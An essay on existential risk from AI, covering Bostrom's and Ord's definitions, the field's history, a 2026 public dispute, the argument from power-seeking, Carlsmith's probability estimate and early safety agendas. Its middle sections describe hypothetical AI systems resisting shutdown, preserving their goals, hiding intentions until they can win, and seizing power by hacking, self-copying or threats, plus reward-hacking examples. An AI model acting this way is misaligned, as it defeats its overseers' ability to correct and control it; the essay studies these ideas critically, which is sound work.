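# Existential Risk from AI as a Research Agenda, and Its Critics

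## What existential risk means and how AI safety research took it up

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). The worry about AI is that people will build machines more capable than themselves, fail to control them, and die or lose their say over the future. Since about 2000, a research field called AI safety has grown up around preventing this, though the term is also used more broadly for all research on preventing harm from AI systems. The field began with a few philosophers and essayists and now has staff inside the companies that build the most advanced systems. It also has many critics. Some argue that the threat rests on mistaken ideas about machines, and others that the research focuses on the wrong problem, because harm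 comes through institutions and the people who use AI.

### Definitions of existential risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. A danger is "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways of coping, and "terminal" if it kills them or permanently cripples their ability to live the sort of life they aspire to. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, and neither would a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually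 recover from either, though Bostrom adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

"Risk" here also means a probability judged on the available evidence, so a danger that later turns out to have been impossible may still have been a risk. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule the outcome out at the time.

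A decade later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the scheme and divided existential risks into four classes. The first is premature human extinction, the only class that requires anyone to die. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which he defines as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. In "flawed realization", humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismal and cannot be repaired. In "subsequent ruination", it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

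The philosopher Toby Ord brought the idea to a wider public with a simpler scheme. An existential catastrophe, in *The precipice* (2020), is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and it can happen in three ways:

- Extinction leaves a world without humans.
- Unrecoverable collapse leaves humans without civilization and with no way back to it.
- Unrecoverable dystopia leaves "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

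Researchers who study AI are mostly concerned with extinction and with one kind of dystopia, in which people survive but permanently lose control to machines. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, retells such a scenario from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Companies and governments hand law enforcement, management and logistics to AI systems that pursue stand-ins for what people want, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. As the systems grow more sophisticated, their goals gain influence at the expense of human ones. The change doesn't become irreversible at any single moment, and humans may never go extinct, but they lose most of their control. Ord's category is wider, since it would also include a human tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

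### What a quoted probability covers

In ordinary speech, an existential risk is a risk that everyone dies, but the technical sense is broader. Under the 2013 definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if a stable world government permanently blocked all further technological change, even if its subjects lived long and comfortable lives. A nuclear war that killed most of humanity would not be one, provided that the survivors rebuilt.

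Anyone who quotes a probability therefore needs to say which outcome it refers to. Bostrom reported that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century, from every cause and in all four classes, were fairly typical among people who had studied the matter. Ord's widely quoted figures also cover more than extinction. According to the review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at one in six from all causes and one in ten from AI, against about one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from nuclear war. The figure for AI includes worlds in which people live on under a permanent dystopia, so it is not the chance that AI kills everyone. The reviewer suspects that dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of other risks.

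In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* noted that this was his personal view and not the company's. His estimate is a far stronger claim than Ord's one in ten, because it concerns a narrower outcome and a tenth of the time. Accepting it means putting the chance of an AI catastrophe in Ord's sense above one in ten, but a person can accept Ord's number and still think Hubinger's is much too high.

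Estimates like these also change as people repeat them. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* replaced Hubinger's "the next decade" with "this decade", which makes the deadline about six years earlier. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's writing for himself, described the feared outcome as human extinction "or similarly bad" in a post that LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reproduced in part. His wording returns to the broader sense of existential risk, which includes outcomes other than extinction.

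Supporters of the broad definition keep it despite the confusion it causes because they think any outcome that forfeits humanity's future is comparably bad, whether or not it leaves survivors. Bostrom draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought, unlike most people, that the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only the war that kills everyone also wipes out all later generations. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length lie ahead. Cutting the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ (100 million) lives in expectation.

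Critics object to this step. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* contrasts the "colloquial" definition with the "canonical" one and advises readers not to care about the latter, because it builds in a particular vision of utopia, with space colonies, vast numbers of digital people and the greatest possible control over nature. It argues that most of humanity never asked for this future and that many might lose by it. The objection has force against the 2013 text, which defines three of its four classes in terms of technological maturity. It has much less force against the concern that everyone could die. Truthdig agrees that people should care about that and disputes only whether AI could cause it. Ord also offers an argument that appeals only to the suffering and death of people alive today as a reason to reduce the risk.

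A person's moral views can also change which outcome looks worst. Some philosophers hold that it is bad to create miserable people but not good to create happy ones. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that someone with this view might fear a permanent dystopia far more than a peaceful extinction. Giving both outcomes a single probability hides the moral choice about which is worse.

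### Four terms from the field

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. People disagree about which tasks count and how well a system must perform them, so some may call a system AGI while others don't. Partly for this reason, as Burden notes, some researchers prefer the term "transformative AI", which refers to how much a system changes the world, whatever its level of intelligence.

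*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. A system could be an AGI without being superintelligent, and most arguments about extinction concern systems well beyond the human level.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Burden defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A system that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned under this definition but dangerous to everyone else. This is one reason researchers list deliberate misuse as a separate source of existential risk.

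*AI ethics* is research on the harms AI does to people now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation, and on who is responsible for them. A typical example is Truthdig's criticism of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over the treatment of workers who helped prepare its training data. A contractor paid people in Kenya as little as $1.32 an hour to sort through descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, and the work traumatised some of them. AI ethics and AI safety study many of the same systems, but the fields have different histories and their researchers often distrust each other.

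### From speculation to the AI companies

The central idea predates the field. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and research on existential risk from AI has largely been about that condition.

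For several decades the idea remained speculation. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge discussed it in a 1993 essay that raised the prospect of human extinction, and the astronomer Martin Rees later placed writers like Vinge at, or even beyond, "the visionary fringe". In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute first aimed to build advanced AI because of the enormous good it might do. Yudkowsky thought at the time that such a system would be controllable if its makers could give it a friendly disposition. The institute later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to its dangers. Burden, whose history covers these years, cannot date the change exactly, but by 2012 the institute had changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

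Academics at first treated AI as one item on a long list of risks. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom placed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the ways intelligent life might come to a sudden end, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in. He ranked them roughly by likelihood, to give others something to argue with. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and in 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, which mainly argues that a superintelligent system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist interference. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and the field then attracted talent and money.

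From 2012, faster hardware let engineers train large neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Safety researchers had previously used decision theory to reason about ideal agents, since no system worth testing existed, but now they could run experiments. From about 2016, the leading laboratories, including OpenAI and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), hired safety researchers. According to the Los Angeles Times, disagreement over the danger was one reason a group left OpenAI to found Anthropic. As a result, many of the people who study the threat work for the companies building the systems they fear. Supporters say this gives researchers access to the systems that matter most, while critics see a conflict of interest.

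Governments began to pay attention in 2023. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement used the word "extinction" rather than "existential risk", so the signatories endorsed the narrow sense of the term. Opponents replied within days. Human Rights Watch wanted scientists to concentrate on known harms, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected to hearing the warning from people who had invested billions of dollars in the technology. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, answered that societies can manage several risks at once.

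In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced AI models. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, checks models for dangerous capabilities and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It depends on companies for access to their models. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had not provided its latest model to security organisations outside the United States, according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*.

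### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and set off the most public round of the argument so far. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. He accused both companies of racing towards a self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, put the risk at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Both men said that current models pose no threat of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. The Los Angeles Times gathered two kinds of rebuttal, without naming who made them. Optimists answered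 that companies test and monitor their systems, that people have prevented most predicted disasters by fixing problems as they arose, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world. Cynics answered that the big companies advertise the danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. The cynics' explanation does not fit Coxon well, because he left Anthropic after only four months, before any of his equity vested, as he told Axios in an interview reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. His sincerity does not establish that he is right, and it is weak evidence about his former employers' motives.

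Four questions divide those who share Coxon's fear from those who do not. Do AI systems pursue goals of their own? Could a machine more intelligent than people gain the power to kill or subdue all of them? How far can anyone rely on a stated probability of an event that has never happened? Does attention to extinction draw money, talent and political effort away from the other risks of AI? A person's answer to one question need not determine their answers to the others. Someone may accept that AI systems will have goals but deny that they could overpower people, or may fear that outcome and still think that present research is a poor way to prevent it.

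## The case that AGI threatens human life

People who share Coxon's fear mostly rely on one line of reasoning, which philosophers call the argument from power-seeking. They do not predict that machines will come to hate people. They predict that someone will build a system that is better than people at planning and acting in the world, that it will have goals its makers did not choose, and that people will be in its way. In their terms, the argument runs as follows:

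1. People will build AI systems more capable than themselves, because such systems will be extremely useful.
2. These systems will get their goals from a training process that nobody fully controls, so some of them will want things their makers did not intend.
3. Whatever a system wants, it can usually get more of it by staying in operation and controlling more resources.
4. A capable enough system could take those resources even if people resisted.
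5. People could not reverse the outcome, because the system would have both the means and a reason to stop them.

### Capable machines with unintended goals

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives one of the most careful versions of the argument. It begins by observing that humans have changed their environment far more than any other species has, largely by thinking, learning and cooperating. The human brain is unlikely to be the upper limit on those abilities. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs about two billion cycles a second, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. Speed and size alone don't make a system good at planning, but computers are free of these biological limits.

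Carlsmith worries about what he calls "APS" systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and their model of the world is accurate enough to predict what they would gain by having power over people. A system could meet all three conditions without being a superintelligence.

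Some writers compare humanity's position with that of chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, while people will make many of the decisions that shape an AI system.

The second step of the argument is that those decisions may not achieve their aim. Engineers reward a modern AI system for good performance in training and keep whatever internal workings produce that performance, rather than writing its goals line by line. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument as a whole, describes two ways this can go wrong. A system may find a way to earn the reward without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking.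 For example, an agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head. A system may also learn a goal that fits only the training environment. An agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom set out what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. On this view, intelligence is skill at finding means to an end, and it does not settle which ends are worth having. This was his answer to the objection that a truly intelligent machine would realise that killing people is wrong. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better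 at losing, but would not lead it to conclude that it ought to win.

The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. It allows for a superintelligence that cares about nothing except the digits of pi, but does not show that anyone is likely to build one. Carlsmith points out that intelligence and decent goals might still go together in practice, for instance because of how people train these systems. The thesis therefore removes one reason to expect a superintelligence to have good goals, but leaves open how likely bad goals are.

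### Instrumental convergence

If goals could be almost anything, it might seem impossible to predict what a superintelligence would do. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that some predictions are possible all the same, and Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. Very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. Bostrom listed five of them:

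- Self-preservation, because an agent that no longer exists can't pursue its goal.
- Keeping its present goals, because a future self with other goals would stop working towards them.
- Greater intelligence, which helps with almost any task.
- Better technology.
- More resources.

Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi. More computing hardware would always help, so the machine has a reason to acquire material without limit, including the material in human bodies. It also has a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off. In Yudkowsky's much-repeated line, the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

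Carlsmith defends a narrower claim, his version of instrumental convergence. He argues that, by default, a strategically aware system that plans in pursuit of a flawed objective will also seek power in ways nobody intended, at least in some circumstances. To distinguish this from other failures, he imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because its objectives are flawed, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer, but humanity's future is not at stake. The danger would be of a different kind if the system broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or fought the engineers who tried to remove it.

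Carlsmith presents this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training will presumably penalize any attempt to gain power that the trainers can see, and it might produce systems that never consider such plans. But such a system would have to understand the world well enough to know that power would help it and still consistently disregard this, which Carlsmith thinks may be hard to achieve.

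### What the power-seeking theorem proves

These arguments depend on examples, and sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun have replied that the examples project human ambition onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter mathematically. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model of decision-making with a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward possible.

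They define the power of a state *s* as follows:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Power here means the ability to do well at many different goals. R is a reward function, V\* is the most reward an agent could earn under R starting from *s*, and E is the average over all the reward functions under consideration. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

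Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever, and its average reward is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one receives the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. The second agent has more power because it has more options, and the calculation doesn't assume a human-like wish to dominate.

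The theorems concern shuffling a reward function, so that the same rewards are assigned to different states. Roughly, if one action opens up all the options that another does, or an exact copy of them, it is optimal under at least as many shufflings. In one example, an agent can enter a small room, enter a larger room, or shut down. It could stay forever in any of four states, only one of which is shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that an agent maximising its long-run average reward does best to avoid shutdown under at least half of all shufflings. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the figure for this example to at least three-quarters. The share may be far higher in a game like Pac-Man, where there is one way to die immediately but there are thousands of ways to carry on.

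This is a real result, but it falls well short of showing that AI will overpower people. It applies to optimal policies in finite models, and trained systems in complicated environments are rarely optimal. It counts every shuffling of the rewards equally, whereas developers try to choose good rewards, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, and say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

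Thorstad uses an invented case to question whether counting options predicts what agents do. In it, engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than either room, so by the same theorem most shufflings favour going there. If real agents would go there, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then counting options is a poor guide to their behaviour. A defender could answer that real systems will care about the world outside Dreamland. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about their goals, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to work without assumptions of that kind.

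### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises the more general objection that Bostrom conflated two claims. The first is that resources and power would be useful to a superintelligence if it had them, and the second is that it would be rational for the superintelligence to pursue them. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, yet most people do not try to become billionaires, because the attempt would require them to give up too much and would probably fail. The prediction of catastrophe depends on the second claim, which does not follow from the first.

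Gallow then tests the second claim under assumptions that favour the pessimists. He imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she is more likely than chance to make. He finds that she leans towards choices that leave less to luck, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or the acquisition of resources. For example, if Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her. Gallow concludes that the tendencies he did find "at best weakly" support the claim that catastrophe is the likely result.

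Gallow's finding about later choices partly agrees with Turner and colleagues, but he denies that keeping choices open is the same as seeking power in the ordinary sense. Getting rid of humanity might even close off options, since it would leave Sia with fewer agents to deal with. Other philosophers dispute goal preservation, the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirms. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue any goal it has.

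For the argument to work, AI systems must also want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept humanity's permanent defeat to get it. Thorstad points out that he would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without destroying all its rivals, because it may place some value on the people who live in them.

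Defenders can reply that bank robbers are rare because nearly all humans share values that hold them back, and that nobody knows how to guarantee that training will give an AI the same values. Thorstad doubts that an AI's values would differ so much from ours. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the old picture of a machine that follows instructions so literally that it causes disaster, but weaker evidence about motives, since a system can describe the right thing to do and still not do it.

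Given these objections, defenders of the argument can no longer rely on the variety of possible goals alone. They need evidence about the goals that training actually produces, and Gallow himself calls for more careful empirical work instead of speculation.

### Taking power and keeping it

A system that seeks power may fail to get it. Carlsmith lists many routes to power, including hacking, earning or stealing money, copying itself onto other machines, and paying, persuading or threatening people. He also lists many obstacles, including that computer security will improve, that people will have trustworthy AI systems on their side, and that laboratories and factories are slow to build and hard to hide. He expects early failures that do serious damage but that people contain, followed by new laws, product recalls and perhaps international agreements.

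The case for irreversibility rests on a difference between AI and earlier dangerous technologies. A power-seeking system would try to spread and find ways to defeat efforts to remove it, whereas radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but does neither. The system might also behave well for years, because an early attempt to take power would risk detection, and act only once it expected to win, so people would have learned little from its good behaviour.

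### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. For each premise, the table gives his probability, the chance that it and all the earlier premises are true, and what the final probability would be if that premise were certain.

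| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Final answer if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
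| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The product is about 5%. The third and fifth premises matter most because they have the lowest probabilities and so the most room to rise. Doubling the probability that safe systems will prove hard to build, the third premise, to 80% raises the product to about 10%. Someone who trusts people to contain the damage might instead put the fifth premise at 5%, which lowers the product to about 0.6%. Treating the first premise as settled raises the starting figure to 7.9%.

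Raising the first five premises to 75%, 85%, 50%, 75% and 45%, an increase of at most ten percentage points each, doubles the result to about 10%. In May 2022 Carlsmith said his own estimate had risen above 10%. His earlier sensitivity tests, using low and high values for every premise, had produced results from about 1% to about 40%, and he called the numbers unstable and subjective.

A known weakness of this method is that splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the final estimate, because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a limited test, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He would also add a percentage point or two because a catastrophe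 could happen even if one of the premises were false.

Like Ord's figure for AI, the 5% includes outcomes in which people survive. It leaves out disasters that people cause by using obedient AI for bad ends.

### Default outcome or serious possibility

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, make a much stronger claim. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, every human being will die. They consider this the default outcome, and Yudkowsky called it "the obvious thing that would happen" in a 2023 passage that Gallow quotes. They want an international ban on building such a system.

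Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is conditional, so it is fairer to compare it with Carlsmith's estimate if his first two premises are assumed true. The probabilities he gives the remaining four premises multiply to about 10%, compared with 5% for all six. If he put each of the four at 99%, the result would be about 96%. Part of the remaining difference arises because Yudkowsky and Soares write about superintelligence, and an APS system may be much weaker.

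Bengio and Hinton take the danger seriously but do not treat death as the expected result. Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20%. Bengio has proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The proposal makes sense only if he thinks better design could avoid much of the danger.

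The main disagreement is whether people will be able to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that rewarding a behaviour does not reliably give a system the goal its developers intended. They compare training with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans use contraception. They also think that humanity gets only one attempt, because a method that works on weak systems may fail on the first one strong enough to kill everyone, and nobody would be left to correct it. If they are right, years of safe products are weak evidence that a much stronger system will be safe. More cautious pessimists expect progress to be gradual enough for people to learn something useful about stronger systems from failures in weaker ones.

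The two sides also disagree about how much an abstract argument can establish. Yudkowsky and Soares reason from how optimisation works in general to a near-certain conclusion about machines that don't exist yet. Gallow's and Thorstad's objections count heavily against that confidence, because each step of the general argument needs further assumptions about particular systems. The objections count much less against an estimate of 10%, which leaves plenty of room for the argument to be wrong.

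### Why a small probability might be enough

Preventing a catastrophe can be a priority even for people who think it is unlikely, just as people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. People usually compare risks by expected loss, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. If the loss is large enough, even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal.

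One version of this argument is based only on the lives of people alive now. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the chance that everyone dies by a tenth of a percentage point would save about eight million lives in expectation. This requires no unusual moral beliefs, and governments reason in much the same way about the safety of dams and aircraft. But the same calculation should include AI's benefits to these people. If advanced AI would cure major diseases, delaying it would also lead to deaths, and anyone who favours a delay has to show that the reduction in risk outweighs those deaths.

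The other version of the argument also counts future generations, and it usually appeals to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. If only living people count, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, which is comparable to what many public health programmes could achieve. Including Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives raises this to 10 billion, which almost nothing else could match.

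The longtermist version is therefore very hard to refute with evidence, since nearly any probability above zero is enough to support it. Supporters consider this a correct response to enormous stakes, while critics take it as a sign that the reasoning is flawed. The longtermist version also depends on the disputed moral premise that creating additional happy lives has value. People who reject that premise can discount most of the 10¹⁶ lives and still care about the eight billion people alive today. Thorstad notes that longtermism also depends on the case for AI risk. Many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century, so if the argument from power-seeking is weak, their case for putting the far future ahead of poverty, global health and climate change is weaker too.

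Thorstad maintains that the attention governments and donors now give to this risk calls for a correspondingly strong argument. Someone who reasons by expected loss can answer that an argument with a one-in-twenty chance of being right already justifies a great deal of work. This reply succeeds only if there is some basis for the one-in-twenty estimate. If the premises give no real support to the conclusion, the threat from AI is one of many disasters that nobody can rule out, and its size alone does not put it ahead of the others. Either way, the case for more work also depends on how far that work would lower the risk, which Carlsmith deliberately did not address. A 10% danger that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less money than a 1% danger that people could cut in half.

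## How safety research turns the threat into computational problems

Most people who try to reduce the risk from AI are computer scientists, and they can't run an experiment on the loss of humanity's future. They need smaller problems on which a program can succeed or fail today, and since about 2014 they have used much the same method to find them.

Safety researchers start from the fear that people will lose control of a powerful machine. They model the machine as an agent, a program that acts to achieve an objective, which is usually to maximise a number. Losing control then means that the agent does something its designers did not intend. The researchers ask what kind of mistake would cause this, look for a method that makes the mistake rarer, and build a test to score the method. The table shows these steps for three common types of mistake.

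| Type of mistake | Example | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | A cleaning robot, rewarded for seeing no mess, disables its own vision | Learn the objective from human judgements | How often people prefer the new behaviour |
| Wrong generalisation | The robot cleans a factory as it learned to clean an office, and causes an accident | Train and test on unusual cases | Share of unusual cases it handles safely |
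| Opaque reasoning | A model gives a false account of how it reached an answer | Examine the model's internal workings | How well the findings predict its behaviour |

A good score is evidence about the original fear only if each of these steps is sound. A real system may not have an objective that anyone could write down, its designers may not intend what is good for humanity, and the test may measure something other than the mistake it was meant to measure.

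### The agendas from 2014 to 2020

MIRI produced the first detailed agenda, which started from the threat of advanced AI. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) quotes the agenda's opening argument that, barring catastrophe, progress in AI will one day produce agents at or above the human level, and probably superintelligent ones later. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* divides the research into mathematical problems of designing highly reliable agents, designing agents that tolerate errors, and specifying values. The problems listed under reliability include "logical uncertainty", which is how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, and "Vingean reflection", named after Vernor Vinge, which is how an agent could have good reason to trust a successor more intelligent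 than itself, whose actions it can't predict in detail.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) moved the work to machine learning systems that engineers were already building. It dealt with accidents, in which a system does harm its designer did not intend, and sorted them by where the design went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, which can lead to side effects or reward hacking. The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check often enough whether the system is meeting it, a problem the paper called scalable oversight. Or the objective may be right but the learning process at fault, as when a robot experiments with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or meets conditions unlike those it was trained in.

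"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, uses side effects to show how hard a safety problem can be even without a superintelligence. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path if that is quicker. Designers can't list every possible breakage, so they might penalise any change to the room. But the robot would then also resist changes that other people made. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot did nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot's influence, measured by how precisely it controls its surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit on this measure, because the robot can either press it or not. The robot could also reduce its penalty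 by smashing the vase, which removes the option of breaking it later.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deliberately leaves out superintelligence. It argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that doing so can lead to imprecise speculation. This made the subject respectable among engineers, but it also let researchers work on AI safety without any opinion about extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases to look for what a technical classification misses. It was an early step towards the sociotechnical criticism of the field.

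By 2021, large language models had become a safety concern. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) proposed four areas of work: robustness to rare events and attackers, monitoring, alignment, and "systemic safety", which includes using machine learning to defend computer networks and improve political decisions. They wanted monitors to look for abilities that a model's makers had not noticed. For instance, after one image generator was released, users discovered that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made the pictures much better. Hendrycks and colleagues also discussed causes of harm outside the model. They described how Boeing, keeping pace with its competitors, took shortcuts on the 737 MAX that led to two crashes and 346 deaths, and they warned that competition could lead AI companies to take shortcuts too. The research they proposed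 was still mostly technical, because they expected most of their readers to be machine learning researchers.

Critch and Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. MIRI's agenda, which is on their list of earlier agendas, starts from superintelligence but turns to the design of agents after a two-page introduction. They gave several reasons for this. Computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm their work might do, and some academics avoided a subject that the press treated as science fiction. Most work relevant to extinction is also relevant to smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it in terms of those problems.

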